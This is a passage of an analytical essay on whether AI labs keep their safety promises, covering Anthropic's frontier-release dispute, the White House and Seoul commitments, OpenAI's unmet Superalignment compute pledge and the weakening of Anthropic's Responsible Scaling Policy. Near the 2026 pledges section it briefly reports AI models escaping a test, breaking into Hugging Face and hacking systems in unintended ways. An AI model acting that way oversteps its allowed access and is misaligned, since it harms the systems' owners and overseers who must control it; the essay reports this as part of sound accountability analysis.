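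In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. Samin asked what finding would change the leaders' minds and what they would then do, and found no published answer. Without one, Anthropic could keep training larger models indefinitely and say it was keeping its word.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

The most heated dispute is about a promise that Anthropic may never have made. Several people believed it had promised not to advance the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time, so that other labs would feel less need to hurry.

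In *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a discussion from March 2024, the pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled talking with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern came away thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only "second-best models" and let somebody else go first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly understood Amodei to be making a commitment. Moskovitz's statement is no longer online, so readers depend on people who saw it. Samin added that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had also invested in Anthropic, had the same impression.

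Others remember it differently. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in the 2024 discussion that while looking into the company before joining, he never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He said the company then had a "more amorphous" strategy of thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. Several employees who were asked about the matter at a social gathering said that avoiding advances in the state of the art had perhaps been what Anthropic was trying to do in practice, but never an explicit commitment.

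Memories like these are easily distorted. Samin's post at first quoted an employee for the line about staying near the front of the field, but not at the very front. The wording was the LessWrong commenter's paraphrase from 2023, introduced with "something like". When a reader pointed this out, Samin removed the line and apologised. Another person recalled an employee saying that Anthropic meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind, but the employee later denied it.

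Anthropic's written statements are much weaker than what Gwern and Moskovitz understood. In 2023 Anthropic argued that safety researchers needed frontier models, because the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. It did not want to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also refused to let "excessive caution" leave the most safety-conscious researchers far behind. It said it did not want to speed up progress only as a reason for not publishing research. A reader could infer some restraint from these statements, but not a rule about second-best models.

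In a leaked pitch to investors, however, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". One participant in the 2024 discussion concluded that if Amodei had told investors this while promising Moskovitz not to take a meaningful lead, he must have lied to one of them. Gwern disagreed, arguing that a lab could release only the second-best model, keep improvements in reserve, and still be so far ahead of newcomers that none would spend the billions needed to compete. That is coherent, though it would be odd to leave this strategy out of a pitch to investors.

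When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it was pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities and that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer the technology. How far it had pushed them is less clear. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* reported a score of 86.8% on a broad test of knowledge, against 86.4% for its nearest competitor. But Anthropic had mostly compared the model with the original GPT-4, by then a year old, and the post that opened the 2024 discussion found that a newer GPT-4 did better on every test for which both had scores. A critic in that discussion remarked that Anthropic had misled people either about the model's lead or about its intention not to take one. The company was clearer in 2026, when its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that new funding would help it "stay at the research frontier".

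Amodei's later account makes it more likely that Anthropic really had a policy of letting others go first. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he said that Anthropic waited until someone else released a model, then decided that "the arms race has kicked off" and it could release its own. Gwern spoke with him about a month before ChatGPT came out. If Amodei sincerely held the policy in October 2022 and dropped it within months, that would explain what Gwern heard.

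But in March 2023 the company explained its release of Claude by saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That implied Anthropic should think hard before releasing the next model that was clearly ahead, whereas Amodei's 2026 reasoning implied that the limit on such releases disappeared as soon as the race began. People who read the 2023 document had some grounds for expecting the limit to last.

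No written promise has come to light, so the charge that Anthropic broke one fails. There is better evidence that it let people wrongly believe it wasn't racing. That belief helped the company, because it made people who did not want to join a race more willing to work for it or support it. A lab acting in good faith might well have changed the policy after ChatGPT, but it would probably have told the people relying on it. I would expect a lab that cared less about misleading them to stay silent more often, so Anthropic's silence counts against it, though the record does not show whether Amodei chose his words to mislead.

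### Changed minds, dropped balls and hostile critics

An Anthropic employee disputed some of the facts, writing that the company had not tried to kill SB 1047 and that internal pressure was not the only reason it had behaved better than other labs. According to the employee, Anthropic had wanted to turn a strong bill that had no chance of becoming law into a weaker one that might pass, though the governor still vetoed it.

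Other replies accepted most of the facts but objected to the conclusions. The most detailed was from an AI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. He complained that the post did not consider how much of the leaders' inconsistency was deception and how much was people changing their minds, as leaders sometimes must. Someone at OpenAI agreed that the leaders of every AI company had revised their views as the field changed, and recalled that OpenAI had once expected never to need more than 200 employees.

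The researcher also thought that outsiders underrate how many things a lab's leaders have to handle at once, and how easily broadly trustworthy people can neglect a few. He thought the post was written more to lower trust in Anthropic than to find out what was going on there. In his view, "untrustworthy" meant little without a standard of comparison, such as other labs or companies in general. He also questioned the claim that Anthropic was now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI, asking whether it referred to headcount, computing power, executives' time, or only the fact that both companies had products.

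This last complaint is a good reason to read the post as one-sided criticism, whose author chose which facts to include. It doesn't affect whether those facts are true. Anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework, whatever the motives of the person who suggested the comparison.

Overwork is a weaker defence than it looks, because it implies a pattern that can be checked: leaders who neglect things at random should sometimes do so to their own disadvantage. Samin made a related argument about changes of mind. He wrote that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their views should follow a random walk, yet they kept moving towards fewer restrictions. His argument applies conservation of expected evidence to the leaders' opinions.

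The force of this argument depends on how many of the changes were independent. Suppose a lab changes its position six times, always towards fewer restrictions, and a self-serving lab would do this with probability 0.9. If a sincere lab made each change for an unrelated reason, and was equally likely to move either way, it would produce this pattern with probability 1/64. The pattern would then favour self-interest by about 58 to 1. But a sincere lab might have made all six changes for the same reason, because it discovered that its rivals would race whatever it did. If it was as likely to discover this as the opposite, it would produce the pattern with probability 1/2, and the ratio would be only 1.8 to 1. Anthropic's changes probably lie between these extremes, since ChatGPT affected many of its decisions at once.

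A critic compiling a list to show a drift will naturally choose the changes that fit, so a fair count must also include changes in the other direction. For example, Anthropic dropped its restrictive severance terms, though after public criticism.

Samin also relied on an explanation that would cover almost any good deed by a company whose employees care about safety. He conceded that Anthropic had behaved somewhat better than other labs over SB 1047, but said that its need to maintain a good image among its staff fully explained this. To test this explanation, he would have to name something that Anthropic would do if its leaders cared about safety themselves, but would not do merely to please the staff.

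### A plot or ordinary bias

One commenter tried to restate the argument more sympathetically by describing two possible worlds. In the first, Anthropic's leaders are still pursuing their mission, and each troubling decision had a good explanation, which they gave to the staff. In the second, the leaders no longer reliably pursue the mission, and they use their persuasiveness and better access to information to convince employees that every decision served it. Both worlds fit what outsiders have seen. The commenter urged employees to keep both in mind and plan what they would do in the worse one.

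Evidence that is consistent with both worlds can still favour one of them, and the silence about the frontier favours the worse one. But the comment does identify one observation that is nearly worthless. Employees hear a convincing explanation in both worlds, so hearing one gives them very little evidence about which world they are in.

Samin said this was not his view. Another commenter thought neither world was very plausible, because Anthropic employs many people like those who quit OpenAI in protest, and its leaders would find it hard to keep up a coordinated deception among them. The commenter thought it more likely that the leaders meant well and that the company sometimes damaged its mission anyway. As causes besides self-serving bias, the commenter listed employees who cared less about the mission and acted without enough supervision, and the failures in any large organisation that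 are nobody's fault. Samin replied that this list was closer to what he believed.

So one of Anthropic's harshest critics and a commenter who thought its leaders well-intentioned largely agreed about the mechanism. They disagreed about how bad the results were and whether people should rely on leaders under such pressures. Even showing that the leaders were dishonest would not settle whether Anthropic does more good than harm. One safety researcher wrote that they had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour on the frontier question, but that it was probably good that they had pushed the frontier.

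### Making the excuses testable

When defenders say there was an internal reason for a decision, they are often right, since companies can't publish everything about their customers, security or negotiations. The Anthropic employee who disputed the facts about SB 1047 also wrote that they had a lot of non-public information that pointed in very different directions from the post. But capable leaders can find a reason for almost any decision after they have made it, and someone who would have accepted a reason for the opposite decision learns nothing about Anthropic from hearing one. For example, if Anthropic had kept releasing second-best models, a defender could have praised its restraint. When it released better ones, a defender could say that safety research required a place at the frontier.

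A lab can fix this by publishing its reason when it makes a decision, along with what would lead it to reverse that decision. When it released Claude 3, Anthropic could have written that it used to let others go first, that it no longer believed this slowed anyone down, and that it would reconsider if competitors began to hold models back. Critics could then have looked for signs that competitors were responding to Anthropic's releases, and held the company to its commitment to reconsider.

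Confidential reasons are harder to verify, but a lab could record them in a dated memo and give it to an outside auditor. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the memo, a short string computed from the text, and release the memo once it was no longer sensitive. If anyone had changed a word, the fingerprint would no longer match. The lab would have to register only one memo for each decision, because otherwise it could write several and later reveal whichever looked best in hindsight.

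The defence that "a rival would be worse" can justify even more actions, since there is always a rival. Amodei has a more specific version, which he calls a "race to the top". In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure*, he said that by publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had helped people inside other companies argue for similar rules. If he is right, competitors should copy Anthropic's restrictions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar frameworks, which is some evidence for his theory. The theory would look weaker if competitors copied only the restrictions that required no sacrifice from them, or if Anthropic kept relaxing its own to match theirs.

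A defender of a particular release can also name the rival and say what it would have done and how soon. If the defender says Anthropic released a model because a less careful company was a few weeks from releasing an equivalent, the equivalent should appear in a few weeks. If it takes a year, the excuse was wrong in that case, and the defender should trust it less next time.

Competition also justifies only what a lab must do to keep up. One participant in *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, listed things Anthropic could do without dropping out of the race: call on governments to enforce a worldwide pause, try to agree with other labs to slow down, and warn politicians that AI might soon automate office jobs. A lab that says it races only because others do has a strong reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. Quiet lobbying against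 such rules would count against it in a way that releasing a competitive model would not. The lab could still object to a badly drafted bill, but it should be able to say which bill it would support.

The clearest exception a lab can name is a point where it would stop even if its rivals carried on. According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West described Anthropic's scaling policy as having been that kind of promise. Anthropic withdrew the promise in 2026.

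### How much employees' word is worth

Unlike outsiders, employees read internal discussions, watch decisions being made, and can question the leaders directly. One visitor who talked to Anthropic staff heard that people asked Amodei probing questions in meetings and found his answers compelling. The visitor was not fully reassured, because Moskovitz seemed to have found Amodei compelling too.

Staff are also a selected group, because people who distrust a lab's leaders tend not to apply and employees who stop trusting them tend to leave. Those who stay have friends, careers and usually shares in the company, which makes it unpleasant to conclude that it is doing harm. Most have little time to check what the policy team is doing. Until 2024, some people who left had severance terms that kept them from criticising the company, so their silence was weaker evidence than it seemed.

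Selection makes employees' testimony weaker evidence against self-deception by a lab's leaders than against deliberate deception. Suppose that 95 of every 100 employees at a sincere lab would vouch for its leaders. If the leaders were deliberately deceiving everyone, some employees would notice, and perhaps only 60 would vouch for them. If the leaders had deceived themselves, the staff would probably share their beliefs, and 90 might vouch for them. For an observer who starts at even odds between sincerity and deliberate deception, hearing a randomly chosen employee vouch for the leaders raises the probability of sincerity from 0.5 to 0.61. If the alternative is self-deception, the same testimony raises it only to 0.51. Asking a hundred colleagues would not help much to rule out self-deception, because the same hiring and internal arguments shaped all of their opinions.

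Amodei said in an interview reported by The Decoder that many Anthropic employees had turned down lucrative offers from Meta, some without talking to Mark Zuckerberg. Their willingness to give up money is decent evidence that they believe in the company's mission, but weaker evidence about the leaders they believe in.

Testimony about events deserves more weight than testimony about character. If an employee reports that the leaders postponed a launch after a bad test result, colleagues could contradict it, whereas a statement that the leaders are good people is mostly an impression. It also helps to know who saw a statement before publication. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith said he had shown the essay to the communications staff of both organisations, though he was speaking only for himself. This disclosure was to his credit, and it lets readers allow for what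 a new employee might hesitate to write.

Samin asked Anthropic's employees whether they could write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. The employee who had disputed his facts already had written red lines for quitting in protest. Another commenter then asked whether this employee's decision to stay meant that, as far as he knew, the leaders had never lied about anything substantial. When red lines are private, outsiders can't tell whether someone stayed because nothing bad happened or because the list didn't cover what happened. If employees published their lists, or left dated copies with someone outside the company, their decisions to stay would be much better evidence.

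## Signed pledges: the White House commitments and OpenAI's promise of computing power

Anthropic's critics could not produce a written promise about the frontier, so that dispute depended on people's memories of conversations. The labs have signed other promises in public, and anyone can compare the wording with what the labs did afterward.

Signing a pledge is weak evidence of good faith by itself. A lab that turns down an invitation from the White House draws bad publicity, so an insincere lab has almost as much reason to accept as a sincere one. If 95% of sincere labs and 90% of insincere ones would sign, a signature raises the odds that a lab is sincere by only about 6%. The signatories' later actions are better evidence, provided outsiders can see them.

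### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments and no arrangements for monitoring compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked whether companies had kept the eight promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

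OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average score was about 53%, but it varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that made no such models got full marks |
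| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only 5 reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real power |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
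| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The preprint gives the average score for protecting them as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which met all three indicators for this commitment according to the preprint's table but is listed in the text among the eleven companies that met none. Counting Palantir as zero gives 16.7%. The final version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in October 2025, keeps the 17% and the eleven zeros in its abstract, and reports an overall average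 of 52%.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company could just as easily have kept quiet about its work as neglected it. Only the commitment on public reporting, one of the eight, required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its model weights well may not want to reveal its defences to potential thieves, so a zero there is weak evidence of bad faith. A zero for rewarding outsiders who report problems is harder to excuse, because outsiders have to know about a reward for it to attract reports.

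High marks can mislead too. Every company described what its models could do, but such descriptions are also advertising, so an insincere lab would publish them as readily as a sincere one. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, part of that group's lead comes from things its members would have done anyway.

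Vague wording also made the promises easy to keep. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signatures, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI published more than any other signatory, but Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that the company had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week.

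The July 2023 commitments had another gap. They covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could release a slightly weaker model without any testing and still keep its commitments.

### A deadline in Seoul and a late report from Google

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #36* noted that getting labs to adopt such frameworks had been a key goal of some safety advocates.

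The deadline had a visible effect. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher who was in Paris for the summit, reported in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all published frameworks around that time, and that Google DeepMind updated its own. Anyone could check whether a company had published a document by the deadline, but the commitments did not make anyone responsible for judging whether the document was any good.

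Google's next big release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell into that gap. It launched on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. TechCrunch reported in early April that Google considered the release experimental and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available, though anyone with a free account could already use it. A short card appeared in mid-April. Critics, including Wildeford, called it sparse and pointed out that it did not mention Google's own safety framework. Google published more detail later. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them.

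The wording gives both sides some support. The signatories promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. They could also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or expose commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. Google met the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, so the argument was about the promise to be open about applying it.

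Calling the model experimental was a poor excuse for the late paperwork, since Google had offered it to the whole public and people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. But the delay lasted only weeks, and a sincere lab in a hurry might also have been late, so the episode counts only slightly against Google's good faith. It would count more if Google had kept using the excuse for later models.

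### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made a more precise promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI set a goal of solving the main technical problems in four years, and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period. Compute is processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Labs rarely have enough of it, so keeping the promise would have left OpenAI with less each year for training new products and serving customers.

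In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI has never published figures that would confirm or refute the claim about the 20%.

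Five US senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would honour the promise. The company answered that it had committed the compute to safety work over several years, and had always intended it for work across the company, not just one team. This is partly fair, because the original announcement said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement promised the compute for one problem, controlling superintelligent systems, and "safety" covers far more than that. In August, Altman restated the promise on X as at least 20% of the company's computing resources. He left out the words "secured to date", so the promise, taken literally, was much larger than the original.

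The promise sounded exact, but it left several terms undefined.

| Question left open | Demanding answer | Undemanding answer |
|---|---|---|
| What had OpenAI "secured"? | Every chip it owned, rented or had on order | Only the chips it was already using |
| What was the 20% a share of? | Capacity, so a fifth of the chips would run for all four years | A single year's computing, spread over four years |
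| When was it due? | In equal parts from July 2023 | At any time before July 2027 |
| Which work counted? | Research on controlling systems smarter than people | Any safety work, including filters for ChatGPT |

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in July 2023. Read strictly, the promise meant running 20 units for four years, a total of 80 unit-years. Read loosely, OpenAI owed only 20 unit-years, and could have provided none of them by the time the team broke up without breaking the promise. The promise would also have mattered less as the company grew. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year, those 20 units would have been 1.25% of the total by July 2027.

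OpenAI could easily have shown that it was keeping its promise by publishing the share of compute that went to this research each quarter, without revealing how many chips it had. A lab that had kept the promise would have had good reason to do this once newspapers reported otherwise, so OpenAI's silence makes it more likely that the reports were right. Its spending on monitoring its models in 2026 is not evidence of how it used its chips in 2023 and 2024.

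A broken promise may have been sincere when it was made. Sutskever helped to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and lost most of his influence when Altman returned days later. The people who had wanted the promise may have lost the power to keep it, which is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. However, the announcement was also a recruitment notice. OpenAI gained researchers and good publicity at once, but would provide the computing power over four years. An insincere lab would have had the same reasons to make the promise, so it was weak evidence of good faith even when OpenAI made it.

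### The pledges of 2026

By 2026 several labs had retreated from earlier promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July edition of the AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalised companies that release their models' weights.

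The grades mostly measure whether a company's precautions are adequate, so a sincere lab could get a bad grade. The grades also depend heavily on disclosure, and the three companies that failed were among the four that did not answer the institute's survey. The reviewers' finding most relevant to good faith is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached set danger levels. Readers can check this without relying on the institute by comparing successive versions of each company's policy.

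On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, employees of several labs published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The list had 1,134 signatures when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it that day in *Pacing the Frontier*: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from other companies. In total, 267 were anonymous.

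The statement is decent evidence that the people who signed it are sincere about safety. Many engineers at rival companies asked for the means to slow their employers down, which is hard to explain if safety talk is only a sales pitch. The statement is weaker evidence about the companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but the endorsement didn't commit either company to spend money or delay a model.

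Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants a halt, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. He objected, for instance, to a line about realising AI's potential, because he thinks AI is more likely to wipe people out. thezvi replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer and less important names. Both can be right, since softer wording lets people with weaker convictions sign, which makes each signature less useful as evidence of what the signer believes.

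The endorsements did give outsiders a standard for judging the two companies' later conduct. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that slowing down together would require ways to verify that every company and country was complying. If OpenAI or Anthropic later lobbied against developing them, its endorsement would make that lobbying look worse.

The White House collected new promises two months later. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of checks on the most capable models:

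- controls on dangerous capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team to confirm that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else

The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which models from three of the signatories had recently done.

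The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments in that outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor or set up a board committee. The 2023 signatories promised to "advance privacy", which has no clear test. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements. News reports mention no deadline, no standard for the audits and no duty to publish the results. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors have a reason to be lenient, a problem the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has raised about similar proposals.

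The companies had plenty to gain by signing. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The companies could respond to that worry by signing, without accepting any new rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Amodei's remark is slightly better evidence of good faith than his signature, because he risked annoying the president.

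### What makes a pledge worth more than talk

Voluntary pledges can gain legal force after companies sign them. Wildeford argues that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what others in its industry do, so a widely adopted pledge can become a standard that victims use in a lawsuit. Some American states have also begun to make safety frameworks legally enforceable. But a company can usually withdraw its pledge before either happens. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the promise in 2025.

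A pledge is much better evidence when it names a quantity, a date and someone who can check. The Seoul frameworks were due by a set date and easy to look up, and many companies delivered them. OpenAI promised a quantity of computing power but didn't define what the figure covered or appoint anyone outside the company to measure it. It could have, for example, promised that research on controlling superintelligent systems would use at least 5% of its July 2023 computing capacity by July 2024, and that a named accounting firm would publish the result that August.

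Suppose 80% of sincere labs and 30% of insincere ones would keep such a pledge, and an observer starts with a 0.5 probability that a lab is sincere. If the checker reports that the lab kept its pledge, the observer should raise that probability to 0.73. If the checker reports that the lab broke it, the probability should fall to 0.22. Without a checker, the observer has only the lab's own account, and if 95% of both kinds of lab would say they kept the pledge, that claim leaves the probability at 0.5. A checker also makes the original signature more informative, because a lab that expects to break the pledge has more to lose by signing.

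The neutral auditors that Brundage suggests could check even promises about security. Each signatory of the 2026 accord could adopt his idea without waiting for the others, by naming its auditor and a date for the first public findings. A lab could hardly cite competition as a reason to refuse, since publishing an auditor's name would not slow its research.

Even a checked pledge proves little if the target is too easy. A lab that already devotes 10% of its compute to safety could promise 5%, pass an honest audit and change nothing. Labs should therefore publish the current figure next to the promised one. Wang and her co-authors similarly wanted the White House signatories to report within six months what they had done about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

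## A promise to pause, withdrawn: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Unlike a pledge to spend computing power on safety, this promise could stop the lab from training its next model. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026, without ever having had to pause. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met a danger threshold much like one the old promise had covered.

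### The promise and its exceptions

The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As its models became able to do more harm, Anthropic would have to meet a higher level before going further. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. If its models outran its safeguards, it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces that sentence, which Anthropic had printed in bold on the policy's second page. (Mowshowitz publishes as thezvi.)

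The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover ordinary competition. If another developer passed one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

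From then on the promise depended on what rivals did, but Anthropic kept describing it in strong terms. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opens by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy's versions, and the policy itself contains a fuller list of changes.

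| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals' conduct; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two; end of a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below |
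| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic remained free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
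| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; complete risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regularly cleared staff |

Anthropic also admitted some small breaches. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. An insincere lab would have been less likely to volunteer this, since outsiders could hardly have found out. But Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by giving itself more time, and it considered the admitted breaches harmless.

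### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The policy came closest to requiring a sacrifice from Anthropic in May 2025, when the company switched on ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers that screened users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require any of this. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on an effective altruism forum, one commenter quoted the company's statement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold. Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. A lab that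 wanted to avoid acting could have cited that uncertainty as a reason.

The safeguards also took a lot of work. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, described staff in many departments fitting the classifiers into products, handling complaints about wrongly blocked requests and deciding which customers should get exemptions. He believed Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse in this area without something like the RSP.

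Days before switching on the safeguards, however, Anthropic relaxed its security requirement so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It explained, reasonably, that very few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. But a lab that relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it can expect suspicion, even when the change is sensible. The episode is moderate evidence of good faith. Anthropic accepted a burden it could have argued its way out of, but it has since called that burden reasonable, and it did not have to delay its research.

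### What version 3.0 removed, and what still binds Anthropic

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the company's old promises into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, though it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Protecting model weights from the most capable states moved to the second list. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with looser ones that it will tighten if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

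Much of the argument that followed was about the word "commitment", which people used for promises of very different strength.

| | What the speaker tells others | When the speaker may change course | What others can fairly complain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | You can count on this even if I come to regret it | When an exception stated at the start applies, or the people relying on it agree | Any other departure, even for a good reason |
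| Policy | This is our rule until we change it | After following the procedure for changing it | Breaking the rule while it is in force, or changing it secretly |
| Intention | This is what we now plan to do | When the plan changes | Misdescribing the plan |

Anthropic worded the old RSP as a commitment and kept the power to amend it as a policy. Most of what remains in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is policy in this sense. Until it changes the text, the company must:

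- keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against help with chemical and biological weapons
- publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and its riskiest internal ones
- let staff report breaches anonymously, and not use employment agreements to stop anyone raising safety concerns
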